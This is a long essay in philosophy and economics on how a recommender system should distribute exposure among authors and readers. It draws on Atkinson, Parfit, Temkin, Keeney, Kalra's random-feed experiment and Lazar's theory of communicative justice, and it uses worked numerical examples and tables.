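Atkinson was writing about income and assumed that more is better. The theorem doesn't need that assumption when the total is fixed. Suppose every view lowers its author's welfare by some constant amount, in addition to its other effects. The sum of welfare falls by that amount times the number of views, which is the same for every division, so the ranking of divisions doesn't change.

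For example, if x views give an author a benefit of √x, the unequal division of 100 views is worth 12.6 and the equal one 22.4. If we then subtract 1 for each view, the totals become −87.4 and −77.6. No number of views now leaves an author better off than having none, because √x is never larger than x for whole numbers, but the equal division is still better by 9.7.

The ranking of the two divisions depends on curvature, meaning whether each additional view has a larger or smaller effect than the one before. The table compares the divisions for five value functions. Units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

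| What x views do to an author | Value function | 0, 0, 0, 10, 90 | 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, with diminishing returns | √x | 12.6 | 22.4 |
| Harm that accelerates | −x²/100 | −82 | −20 |
| Help at first, then harm | x − x²/80 | −2.5 | 75 |
| Harm, mostly from the first exposures | −√x | −12.6 | −22.4 |
| Help only from 50 views up | 1 if x ≥ 50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Equalizing exposure lowers the Gini index from 0.76 to 0 in every row, but it improves the outcome in the top three rows and worsens it in the bottom two.

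Each additional hostile view may do more harm than the last. An author can shrug off a few contemptuous readers but may be unable to work or sleep when there are ninety. Under the formula in the table, moving one view from the author with 90 to an author with none spares the first 1.79 units of harm and causes the second 0.01. Spreading out hostile views then reduces the total harm, just as spreading out beneficial views increases the total good, because another view does less good or more harm to someone who already has many.

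A leaked home address probably works differently. Once a few strangers have seen it, the author is no longer safe at home, and each additional stranger adds less harm. Moving a view from the most exposed author to one with no views reduces the first author's harm by only 0.05 but harms the second by 1. The least harmful division therefore gives all 100 views to one person, for a total of −10.

The bottom row could describe a platform that pays authors only if their audience passes a minimum. The best division is 50, 50, 0, 0 and 0, with a Gini index of 0.6. Sen mentions in a footnote that increasing marginal utility raises "deeper difficulties" for the standard argument. Parfit (1995) denies in *Equality or Priority?* that diminishing marginal utility is a universal law.

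In the row where exposure helps and then harms, an author benefits most from 40 views, gets no net benefit at 80, and at 90 is worse off than with no views. Dividing views equally makes all five authors better off, including the one who loses 70 views, so a platform that knew it was in this situation would face no trade-off.

An engineer who knows only whether views help or harm in some setting can't say whether spreading a fixed number of them more evenly would improve outcomes. That also requires knowing the curvature of the effect, which takes at least three points to measure, such as outcomes for similar authors with few, some and many views.

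### What survives when the conditions fail

In practice, changing a recommender also changes the total number of views, since people scroll for longer through some feeds than others. It then matters again whether views help or harm. Giving each of the five authors 20 extra views halves the Gini index either way, but the total value to them rises from 12.6 to 29.4 if x views bring a benefit of √x, and falls from −82 to −142 if the harm accelerates. Doubling everyone's views doesn't change the index, but it makes the accelerating harm four times as large.

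Part of Atkinson's result still holds. Foster and colleagues describe a generalised Lorenz test, proposed by Anthony Shorrocks in 1983, which adds up absolute amounts instead of shares. If the person with least has at least as much as before, the two with least have at least as much between them, and so on up to the whole population, then the change is an improvement whenever benefit is an increasing concave function of exposure. The matching test for accelerating harm starts at the top and requires that the most exposed person has no more than before, the two most exposed have no more between them, and so on. Giving everyone 20 extra views passes the test for benefits but fails the test for harms. Where exposure first helps and then hurts, neither test is enough, and the good and harm have to be added up directly.

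A second condition is that people respond to exposure in the same way. Sen considers someone who, because of a disability, gets half as much utility from any income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. He objects that a utilitarian would make the disabled person doubly worse off, with less income and less benefit from each unit of it. Suppose, similarly, that one author gains ½√x from x views and another gains √x. With 100 views to divide, the total benefit is largest when the first author gets 20 and the second gets 80. For the two to benefit equally, the first would need 80 and the second 20. The Gini index is 0.3 in both cases.

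If exposure helps some people and harms others, the case for equal shares can disappear. Suppose a musician gains √x from x views, and someone hiding from a violent former partner loses √x. Splitting 100 views equally between them gives a total of zero, while giving all 100 to the musician gives 10. Atkinson's theorem still applies within each group of people who respond alike, so a welfarist could support spreading views evenly among musicians while keeping views away from people in hiding.

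The theorem also covers only one good and assumes that nobody's welfare depends on what others receive. Foster and colleagues report Kolm's result that when several goods affect welfare, making each of them more equal separately is not enough. This is a problem for measuring skew by route, as Lazovich and colleagues did for in-network and out-of-network posts. Suppose one author has 40 in-network views and no others, while another has 40 out-of-network views and no others. A change to the software gives the first author 30 views by each route and the second author 10. Inequality halves on both routes, but the authors' total views go from 40 each to 60 and 20. If x views give an author a benefit of √x, the total benefit drops from 12.6 to 12.2.

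How much a person benefits from a gain can depend on what others receive. Foster and colleagues construct a market in which the richest of three people gives a tiny grant to one poorer person and a much larger one to another. Both recipients want to spend all of the new money on the same product, and its price rises by a sixth relative to the other good. The person with the tiny grant ends up with more income but can afford less, and total utility falls from 1,810 to 1,802. The same could happen to authors who compete for customers. A potter who gains five views may sell fewer pots than before if a rival in the same town gains sixty.

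Readers' welfare counts too. Changing five authors' views from 0, 0, 0, 10 and 90 to 20 each moves 70 views, and if x views give an author a benefit of √x, the authors gain 9.7 in total. If readers lose more than about 0.14 per moved view, the change does more harm than good. That is a seventh of what a first view is worth to an author, so even a modest preference for the popular author's posts could outweigh the authors' gain. In Do and Usunier's simulations with music, listeners lost little when exposure was evened out, which suggests that the loss can be small. If the popular author sells fraudulent investments, readers gain from the change as well. The theorem doesn't cover readers' gains or losses, so the analyst has to add them to the effects on authors.

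### Giving priority to people who are worse off

Utilitarians care about total well-being, not how it is distributed. Many people find this unacceptable when a small gain in the total comes at the expense of someone who is already badly off. Parfit describes an alternative, the Priority View (now called prioritarianism), on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is.

It is easy to confuse with the argument from diminishing returns. That argument is about facts: a tenth view may do less for an author than the first did. The Priority View is about the moral importance of a benefit once its size is known. If a struggling person and a comfortable one would each gain exactly one unit of welfare, a utilitarian is indifferent between them and a prioritarian helps the struggling one. In symbols,

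$$W = \sum_i g\big(b_i + v(x_i)\big)$$

where $b_i$ is how well off person $i$ is apart from exposure, and $g$ is an increasing function that rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare.

When people are otherwise alike and $v$ is concave, adding $g$ only strengthens the case for equal shares. When harm comes mostly from first exposures, adding $g$ can reverse the result. The two divisions tie at −100 if an author's harm counts in proportion to its square, and equal shares do better, at −447 against −885, if it counts in proportion to its cube. How steep the weighting should be is a matter of judgement, and Parfit doesn't offer a formula. In the example of the platform that pays only above a minimum, no weighting makes equal shares better, because dividing the views equally removes one author's income and gives nobody else any.

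At the extreme, one could give absolute priority to the worst off. Sen calls a version of this rule leximin and criticises it for ignoring how much people gain or lose and how many of them there are. With harm from first exposures, 20 views each is better under this rule because the most exposed author's loss falls from 9.5 to 4.5. The other four authors lose a further 14.7 between them, but the result would be the same even if there were a million of them.

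Prioritarians can also favour more skew in views, because they look at how well people's lives are going, and someone's share of views is a poor guide to that. Imagine a wealthy hobbyist whose welfare is 100 before anyone sees their posts, and a musician whose welfare is 0. Each gains √x in welfare from x views. A utilitarian with 100 views to give would split them equally. If $g$ is the square root, a prioritarian would give about 91 to the musician and 9 to the hobbyist.

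It can also be unclear who is worse off. Parfit distinguishes people whose lives as a whole go worse, people who are worse off at the moment, and people with the most urgent needs. A rich actor facing a harassment campaign may need help more urgently than an unknown poet who wants readers, even though the poet has had the harder life. Parfit does not think it absurd to put urgent needs first, but he sets that view aside and assumes that priority goes to people who are worse off.

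### Levelling down

Parfit developed the Priority View partly in response to a problem for people who think inequality is bad in itself. Their view implies that a misfortune that brings the better off down to everyone else's level is in one way good, even if it helps nobody. If half the people in the world were blind, blinding the rest would in one way be an improvement. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because they care about people's absolute levels. Parfit points out that people at high altitudes find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

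A recommender can easily level down. Suppose a platform cuts the top author from 90 views to 10 and gives nobody the other 80. The Gini index falls from 0.76 to 0.6. If the views were welcome, the author has lost most of an audience and no other author has gained. If the 90 views were a pile-on by strangers mocking the author, the same cut helps the author. Under accelerating harm, the total rises from −82 to −2. Equality has little to do with why this second change is good, since it would help the author just as much if the other four had no views or a thousand each.

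Egalitarians usually reply that equality is only one of their values, so they would never recommend blinding anyone. Parfit thought this reply missed the objection, which is that levelling down is not good in any way. Parfit (2012) added that a moral theory should be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse, as well as reaching plausible conclusions overall.

Temkin gives a different reply in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He traces the objection's force to an assumption he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. His counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare well and sinners fare badly. In the second, the saints fare as well as they did in the first, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second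 afterlife, yet many people think there is something bad about it. If they are right, the Slogan is false. Temkin adds that prioritarians also depart from the Slogan's spirit, since they think a benefit to a worse-off person improves the world more than an equal benefit to someone better off. He concludes that equality isn't all that matters, but that "it matters some."

The reply shows that the objection is not a refutation, though someone who shares Temkin's view of the sinners could still see nothing good in universal blindness. The dispute matters less for a recommender than one might expect, because Parfit and Temkin would both oppose cutting a welcome audience when no one benefits. They disagree about whether the fall in inequality would be even a small good. Moreover, Temkin objects to undeserved inequality in how people fare, which the Gini index of views doesn't measure. During a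 pile-on, for example, the author with the most views fares worst.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have had a similar argument about differences between demographic groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) objects that most methods define fairness as a smaller gap between groups, and that many of them close the gap by levelling down. For example, if a screening program detects 80% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, lowering the first group's rate to 60% produces perfect parity, but more people die. The size of the gap alone doesn't show who gained or lost. The paper treats parity measures as useful for finding problems but risky for choosing between models, and proposes minimum rates that every group should reach.

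*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule with a threshold can still level down if it only compares groups. For example, a platform required to get the same share of men and women above 50 views could comply by pushing people in both groups below 50. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality between groups with a baseline for each group, which makes it impossible to level down the better-off group.

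That safeguard is harder to use when the total amount of attention is fixed. If the baseline is each author's present number of views, nobody can gain any, because someone else would have to lose them. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down that a fairness method causes from losses that a limited resource makes unavoidable. If views are welcome, the top author's loss is unavoidable when 70 views move to the other four authors, but avoidable when 80 views are thrown away. A baseline set in welfare would be less restrictive than one set in views, since it would allow equal division where exposure helps and then harms. It would still rule out equal division where the benefit is √x, because the top author would lose welfare. A welfarist who accepts equal division in that case has to set the baseline lower, perhaps at an audience large enough to live on.

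The comparison with screening is also limited because detecting more cancers is nearly always better for patients, which makes a minimum detection rate safe to promise. A guaranteed minimum number of views would help a musician but could endanger a person in hiding.

### Objections to counting only welfare

Sen rejects welfarism in the same lecture in which he criticizes Rawls, though that criticism might make him sound like a welfarist. One reason is that some moral claims aren't about well-being. A woman who is paid less than men for the same job can object that she does the same work, without having to show that her life is going worse than theirs. An author could make the same complaint about a recommender that gives her posts less exposure than identical posts by men, even if she is happy and has plenty of readers.

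Another reason is that people adapt. Sen imagines a disabled person who is as happy as anyone else because of a cheerful disposition or low expectations, and doubts that this happiness removes the person's claim to help. Authors who have received threats for years may report little distress at the next one, and a platform that relied on mood surveys would conclude that they can bear more. Sen proposes looking at people's basic capabilities, the important things they are able to do. For an author, these might include speaking in public without having to hire a guard.

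The most serious difficulty for welfarists is the pleasure of the crowd. Under accelerating harm, 90 hostile views reduce their target's welfare by 81 units. If each of the 90 readers enjoys the mockery by one unit, the pile-on produces a net gain of 9. Rawls held that pleasure in other people's deprivation is wrong in itself and that nobody has a claim to it. Sen observes that merely giving such pleasure less weight than the enjoyment of food or work is enough to abandon welfarism, because a welfarist has to count pleasures by their intensity, whatever their source.

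## The view that harmful exposure should be reduced, not shared out

When content is harmful enough, many people want fewer people to see it, however evenly a platform spreads it. In *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich separate two worries that critics of recommenders often treat as one. The worry about overtly harmful content, such as extremist material, is absolute, because any exposure is unwanted. The worry about authors' reach is relative, because it is that some people or groups get a larger audience than others without good reason. Measures of skew suit the relative worry. For harmful content, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting its views without comparing them to anything.

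### The case for counting only the total

If one of five flats in a building contains asbestos, moving some of it into the other four would not improve the building, even though exposure would be more equal and its Gini index would fall. Someone who thinks toxic posts are harmful in the same way has no use for the Gini index as a measure of improvement.

An analyst also needs less information to apply the absolute view. A welfarist has to know how harm grows with each further view, while someone who wants total exposure to fall only has to count views. Counting also doesn't require a comparison feed, and a simulation by Lum and Lazovich shows why that is an advantage. They simulated 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. A ranking algorithm gave some accounts an unearned boost, and users followed each account they saw with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, they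 compared the ranked feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts. When the boost stayed the same throughout, the comparison showed no amplification, because the favoured accounts had already gained followers and filled the chronological feed too. Without that history, a large boost gave them about four times as many impressions as the chronological feed did. A platform that had promoted extremist accounts for years could pass an amplification audit for the same reason, even though its readers saw as much extremist material as ever.

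Some of the harm also falls on people who never see the post. If a video incites violence against a village, the villagers have no obvious reason to care how evenly the platform spreads the video among potential attackers.

Anyone who counts only total exposure still has to decide what to count, and that choice is partly about distribution. Lum and Lazovich recommend tracking impressions, but they also suggest that the important question may be how many people see harmful content "at all". Suppose one reader accounts for 90 of 100 views and another for the remaining 10. If the total falls to 50 views, split evenly among five readers, impressions halve but the number of people reached rises from two to five. The number of people reached is the better measure for a graphic video that harms people the first time they watch it, while impressions are better for posts that wear people down by repetition.

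The premise that any exposure is unwanted is safest for a narrow class of content, such as recruitment videos for terrorist groups, and weaker for a broader class that includes insults and rudeness. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. They also posted less toxic content, so protecting one reader may protect others. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxicity arouses curiosity, which is one reason time spent on a post is a poor guide to whether it benefited the reader.

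In another six-week experiment, on Facebook, X and Reddit, however, filtering out toxic posts and comments increased participants' symptoms of anxiety and depression. Even a hostile exchange shows people that others are around, so removing it may leave them lonelier. The result doesn't justify showing anyone a recruitment video, but it does count against minimising everything a classifier labels toxic.

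### An experiment with random feeds in India

*Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (Kalra, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on what happens when a platform evens out harmful exposure. Kalra worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with almost 200 million monthly users. In February 2023, the platform stopped ranking posts by predicted interest for about 2 million users and showed them randomly drawn posts instead. About 6 million others kept the ranked feed. Users did not know they were in an experiment. Kalra analysed the 231,814 users in the experiment who used the platform in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

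Google's Perspective software scored each post's text for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion. Kalra counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.2, a low threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. Kalra was mainly concerned with posts attacking India's Muslim minority, though the software also detects other abuse.

With the ranked feed, the average user saw 19 toxic posts in a month. The fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic before the experiment saw 38, and the fifth whose feeds had been least toxic saw 10. The most exposed fifth therefore had about 40% of all toxic views and the least exposed about 11%. These views were far less concentrated than authors' audiences on Twitter. The low threshold for toxicity probably explains some of the difference, because mild rudeness is common and a stricter definition would pick out rarer posts with a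 smaller following. Averaging over a fifth of users also hides the heaviest viewers.

In the first month of random feeds, views of toxic posts fell by 27% on average. They fell by 49% in the most exposed group, from 38 to about 19, but rose from 10 to about 13 in the least exposed group. A random feed gives everyone roughly the platform's average mix of posts, so the proportion of toxic posts falls for people whose feeds were more toxic than average and rises for people whose feeds were less toxic.

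The overall drop in toxic views occurred mainly because people with a strong interest in toxic posts used the platform less. Average time on the platform fell by 35%, from almost seven hours a month to about four and a half. The most exposed group viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, while the least exposed group viewed about as many as before. Among all users, the toxic share of posts viewed fell only from 7.4% to 6.8%. In a later survey, heavier viewers of toxic content who had been given the random feed reported spending more time on other video apps than those who had not, although the difference was borderline statistically significant. Some of the toxic viewing may have moved to platforms that Kalra could not observe.

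Users shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Sharing fell less than views did because users became 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen it. The most exposed group had the largest increase in that likelihood. The least exposed group saw more toxic posts but didn't share more of them. In a survey of over 8,000 people after the experiment, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes. The survey could have detected a difference of 5 percentage points.

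The change's effect on users' well-being is less clear. Kalra (2023), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, registered well-being and mental health as outcomes, but the published analysis mostly covers viewing and sharing and leaves mental health to later work. The least exposed users saw three more toxic posts a month, and they may have found these distressing or scrolled past without noticing them.

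### How each view would judge the result

Someone who considers less skewed exposure an improvement would approve of the random feed, because the Gini index of toxic views between a typical user from the most exposed group and one from the least exposed fell from 0.29 to 0.10. Someone who cares only about the total would also approve, but might worry that some of the views may have moved to other apps.

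For a welfarist, the harm to the same two users falls by about 65% if it grows with the square of exposure, and by about 14% if it grows with the square root. The random feed does less harm in both cases because total exposure fell so much. But the welfarist must also subtract whatever enjoyment people lost when their feeds stopped matching their interests, including people who came for devotional posts and good-morning greetings.

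If toxic posts harm whoever sees them, the least exposed users have a complaint despite these totals, because the platform showed them about 30% more toxic content. A Muslim user who had managed to avoid anti-Muslim posts, for example, would still have reason to object even though the average improved.

A more selective policy than a random feed could have avoided that complaint. Kalra also modelled randomising feeds only for people with an above-average interest in toxic posts, but the platform would not test this because it wanted to remain politically neutral. The last row of the table applies a similar policy to the two typical users, assuming that the more exposed one would respond as in the experiment.

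| Feed | Toxic posts seen by least exposed user | Toxic posts seen by most exposed user | Total | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked for both | 10 | 38 | 48 | 0.29 |
| Random for both | 13 | 19.4 | 32.4 | 0.10 |
| Random for most exposed only | 10 | 19.4 | 29.4 | 0.16 |

The selective policy shows both users fewer toxic posts than random feeds do, but its Gini index is higher. An engineer who chose random feeds because they are less skewed would give the least exposed user three extra toxic posts without reducing anyone else's exposure.

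Feeds can also target toxic posts directly. Northwestern University (2026) reports a trial of a feed that downranked prolific "super-posters" and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. Exposure to toxic content fell and people still enjoyed the platform. The feed made all these changes at once, so the trial can't separate the benefit of downranking super-posters from the benefit of showing fewer toxic posts.

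Kalra's sharing figures are a problem for the view that distribution can be ignored. That view seemed strongest when the victims were third parties, such as the villagers threatened by a video. But a toxic post is more dangerous to the villagers when it is shown to someone who will share it. The least exposed users saw more toxic posts without sharing more, so moving views from keen sharers to indifferent readers might protect the villagers even if the total number of views stayed the same. The drawback is that the indifferent readers would see more toxic posts.

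### Sharing a risk that nobody can remove

No platform can delete every harmful post, because its classifiers miss some and its rules permit others. If a fixed amount will still reach someone, advice to reduce the total doesn't help decide who should see it. Public safety analysts have faced the same problem with physical hazards.

It seems fairer for everyone to run a small risk than for one person to run a large one. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that this preference has an awkward consequence. Suppose two people have independent chances $p$ and $q$ of dying from some hazard. Then

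$$P(\text{no deaths}) = (1-p)(1-q), \qquad P(\text{two deaths}) = pq$$

If we hold $p + q$ fixed, the expected number of deaths stays the same, but $pq$ is largest when the two risks are equal. Evening out the risks therefore makes it more likely that both people die, and more likely by the same amount that neither does. When $p + q = 1$, the extreme cases are one person who is certain to die and two people who each face a 50% chance. Let $u(k)$ be the utility of $k$ deaths. Preferring the equal risks means that

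$$\tfrac{1}{4}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}u(2) > u(1), \quad \text{so} \quad u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)$$

Someone with this preference would rather gamble on no deaths or two deaths than accept one death for certain. That conflicts with catastrophe aversion, the wish to avoid many deaths at once even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

A majority of the people questioned about such choices in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) showed aversion to catastrophe. The choice was between the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N and an independent 1 in N risk of death for everybody. With 1,000 people, the independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more do. However, each person's chance of dying was 1 in N under both options, so the answers don't show that people would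 accept putting the whole risk on an identified person.

In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's result assumes independent risks, and they extend the analysis to linked ones. As the two-person case shows, links between people's risks can make equal risks either safer or more catastrophic.

| Arrangement | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
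|---|---|---|---|
| One person is certain to die | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin toss decides which one dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The coin toss gives both people the same risk, with no chance that both die. It is fair beforehand, but its outcome is unequal. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) build this distinction into their model by valuing equity in the process separately from equity in the resulting deaths.

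Harms from a feed are often linked because people copy their friends. If a video of a dangerous stunt prompts one teenager to try it, classmates become more likely to try it too. Showing the video once to 500 pupils at the same school could therefore lead to a worse disaster than showing it once to one pupil at each of 500 schools. Both plans produce the same distribution of views, so any index of exposure would have the same value for both.

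Keeney (1980) writes in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* that a small group often bears the risk of a project such as a power plant while another group gets the benefits. Hazardous waste raises the same problem. A region can store its waste beside one town or divide it among fifty. If small quantities are harmless, dividing the waste solves the problem. But if any leak can ruin a water supply, the region has fifty water supplies to protect and must pay for barriers and inspectors at every site. A single well-built site may be safer, and the region can compensate the town that hosts it. The town still has a fair complaint if it produced little of the waste and never agreed to take it.

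Harmful posts that reach only a few readers are also easier to deal with in some ways, because a platform can offer help to a few thousand people whose feeds are full of self-harm content but not to every user. Whether those readers have the same complaint as the town depends on how the posts reached them. When toxic posts became scarcer, Kalra's heaviest viewers became more likely to share the ones they found, so they seem to have wanted them. A teenager whose feed fills with self-harm posts after she pauses on one has a complaint much more like the town's.

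### Many small harms and a few large ones

A single harmful post may affect a reader too little for the reader to notice, but a platform does not necessarily remove the harm by spreading it this thinly. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, describes a thought experiment of Parfit's in which a thousand torturers each give a different victim a thousand tiny electric shocks, which together cause agony. In the other version, each torturer gives a single imperceptible shock to every one of the thousand victims. None of these "Harmless Torturers" makes a noticeable difference to anybody, yet every victim still receives a thousand shocks. Parfit thought they acted just as wrongly as the ordinary torturers. Similarly, a thousand accounts that each show one extreme diet tip to the same anorexic reader can do as much damage as one account that shows her a thousand.

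McMahan adds a group called the Inflictors, who each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people but never share a victim, so a million people each feel one slight pain. The number of shocks is the same as before, but McMahan considers this less seriously wrong, and thinks it would be hard to believe otherwise even if each Inflictor had five thousand victims. On McMahan's account, how wrong an act is depends partly on the total harm its victims suffer, including harm from other sources.

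The Inflictors example gives the strongest case for spreading harmful exposure thinly, but few readers start from zero as the victims in it do. Kalra's least exposed users already saw ten toxic posts a month on one platform, and they could have seen more elsewhere. If several platforms each treat a few extra posts per reader as trivial, their engineers are in much the same position as the Harmless Torturers.

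Temkin suggests that, in general, it is better for a burden to fall lightly on a vast number of people than for a smaller total burden to fall heavily on a few. This principle allows the total burden to grow, so applying it repeatedly can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a blog post, quotes Parfit's discussion of a similar claim, that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of people another minute. If a million people face this choice a million times, and each receives the extra year once, everyone gains a year but forgoes almost a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

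A platform with 1,000 readers could make a change that spares one reader 100 toxic posts but shows one more to each of the others. If it did this for every reader in turn, each would be spared 100 posts but shown 999 more, a net increase of 899. Sharing out a fixed total doesn't cause this increase. If 100 posts move from one reader to 100 others, average exposure stays the same however often the platform repeats the change.

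T. M. Scanlon gives a reason to protect the person with most at stake even when a great many others lose a little. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's example of Jones, who lies injured in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free Jones only by switching off a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no individual viewer has a complaint nearly as serious. Bertram doubts, somewhat lightheartedly, that this matches most people's convictions. Scanlon had doubts too, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes his later remark that the part of his book on aggregation had seemed the least satisfactory.

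Suppose a platform could spare one reader 90 self-harm posts by showing one post each to 90 other people. Scanlon's reasoning favours the change if the posts would only mildly upset those people. It no longer does if some of the 90 are also at risk and a single post could seriously harm them, because their complaints would then be comparable to the first reader's. A compromise called limited aggregation lets harms add up when they are close enough in seriousness. On this view, saving 1,000 people from paralysis can outweigh saving one life, but curing sore throats cannot, however many people have them.

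It is hard to say how close is close enough. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) presents what he calls a Spectrum Argument. Suppose one reader sees 100 violent videos a week. It seems worse for ten readers to see 99 each, and worse again for 100 readers to see 98 each. After 99 such steps, an enormous number of readers see one video each. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" carries over from each comparison to the next, the last situation must be worse than the first. Many people would say it is better, so Temkin thinks such arguments give reason to question the assumption that "worse than" carries over in this way.

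Someone who counts only the total would accept this series, and would also accept it in reverse, ending with a single reader watching 100 violent videos a week. Scanlon would object on that reader's behalf. The disagreement matters only when a platform can't reduce the heaviest exposure without adding to other people's. Both sides would support a selective policy like the one Kalra modelled if the most exposed readers saw fewer toxic posts and nobody else saw more, which such a policy could achieve.

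## The view that people are owed a fair chance of an audience, which they may decline

On all the views so far, a platform works out what exposure does to people and distributes it accordingly, and those people have no say. Another view holds that a platform owes everyone who posts a fair chance of an audience. People can decline that chance, which makes the view attractive when some authors want to be seen and others would suffer from being seen.

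### Lazar's theory of communicative justice

The political philosopher Seth Lazar develops this view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Theories of free speech mostly concern when a government must leave speakers alone. Lazar thinks they give a platform little guidance, because every way of ordering a feed helps some authors reach readers and hinders others. He compares a platform to an authority that designs the language a community speaks and can update it at will. Telling such an authority not to interfere would make no sense. Lazar therefore proposes a theory of communicative justice, with principles for sharing the benefits and burdens of public communication.

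For speakers, the benefit is positive attention. Being heard has practical advantages, such as finding allies, and Lazar thinks it is also valuable in itself because it shows that others take the speaker seriously. Everyone is owed a minimum of acknowledgement, but not esteem, which is sustained attention that takes a reader considerable effort. Lazar counts abuse among the failings of online communication, so a thousand hostile views would not add to a speaker's share of the benefit.

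Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects of getting a desirable job, whatever their background. Lazar applies this principle to audiences. He accepts that not everyone wants an audience and that talent and effort may affect who gets one, but holds that morally irrelevant facts, such as an author's race, should not. In his view, platforms fall short because they mostly direct attention to people who already have plenty of it, and many platforms seem to favour white men.

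Lazar's principle of fair opportunity resembles the rule that exposure should be proportional to merit, since both allow a skewed distribution. But the merit rule gives exposure to anyone readers would find relevant, whether or not they want it, while Lazar's principle covers people who are seeking an audience.

Readers have interests too, such as forming accurate beliefs and being entertained, and Lazar wants platforms to serve these interests as well as possible. To share the benefits fairly, he applies a version of priority for the worse off to social groups, so that people in marginalised or oppressed groups should not be served worse than others because of their position in society. A minority whose members struggle to find one another online therefore has a special claim that a wealthy reader with a dull feed lacks.

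Rawls put equality of opportunity ahead of his principle for distributing income. Lazar sees no reason to put speakers ahead of audiences in the same way. He thinks a platform should consider making the contest among authors slightly less equal if readers would gain a great deal. Readers' interests can therefore outweigh an author's claim to a fair chance.

The burdens include the work of dealing with abuse. Most platforms let people block anyone who harasses them, but relying on blocking leaves the work to the victims, who often already belong to disadvantaged groups. Blocking also works badly against a crowd. If a thousand people each send one mild sneer, the target has to read each one before blocking its sender, and no single sender has done enough to deserve a ban. Lazar argues that the platform should limit the spread of such posts because it is responsible for combining them into a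 serious harm.

### Being shown and being heard

Cohen and Fung set a less demanding standard in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*. They want rights and opportunities that give people equal and substantive freedom to communicate, together with widespread norms of good conduct. In *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere* (2023), they connect these rights with citizens' ability to form opinions and hold the powerful to account. One of the rights is a fair opportunity for expression, which "is not a right to have others listen" (quoted in Lazar).

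Lazar replies that people can't take part in public debate if nobody hears them. Treating someone as an equal means that at least some of us must not ignore them without cause. He thinks each speaker has a right to a first hearing from some appropriate audience, and can forfeit it by what they say next.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lazar accepts that a platform can show readers a post but can't make them pay attention to it. The most an author could claim from a recommender is therefore a right to be shown. An account and a searchable page might meet Cohen and Fung's standard, but they are of little use to an author with no followers. Early luck also has lasting effects on who becomes popular, so being shown to a few suitable readers at the start is a large part of a fair chance.

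Readers' freedom still limits what an author can claim. Yeo (2023), in *The Individual Goods of Attention and How to Distribute Them*, proposes a libertarian rule for the attention a person can give and, for the attention a person receives, a rule that combines having enough with getting what one deserves. The two rules conflict if every reader freely ignores the same author. A recommender can reduce that conflict by looking for willing readers, but some authors may not have any.

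### Enough of an audience

The idea of having enough comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that economic inequality has no moral importance in itself. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* explains that by "enough" Frankfurt means a standard of reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances but does not depend on what other people have.

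Applied to feeds, Frankfurt's doctrine gives every author who wants an audience a claim to a minimum number of views, and inequality above that minimum doesn't matter. Suppose five authors each need 10 views. If they get 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, everyone has enough and the Gini index is 0.40. If they get 5, 20, 25, 25 and 25, the index is only 0.18, but one author has too few. Under Frankfurt's doctrine, the first division is better than the second, despite being more unequal, and just as good as giving each author 20 views.

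A low minimum can take up only a small share of a platform's views. If a platform had a million authors and 10 million readers who each viewed 100 posts a day, it would have a billion views a day. Guaranteeing every author 100 of them would take up a tenth, while guaranteeing 1,000 would take up all of them and leave readers no choice about what to read. Frankfurt's standard also casts doubt on giving every author the same minimum, because thirty views may be plenty for someone sharing family photographs but far too few for a musician trying to earn a living.

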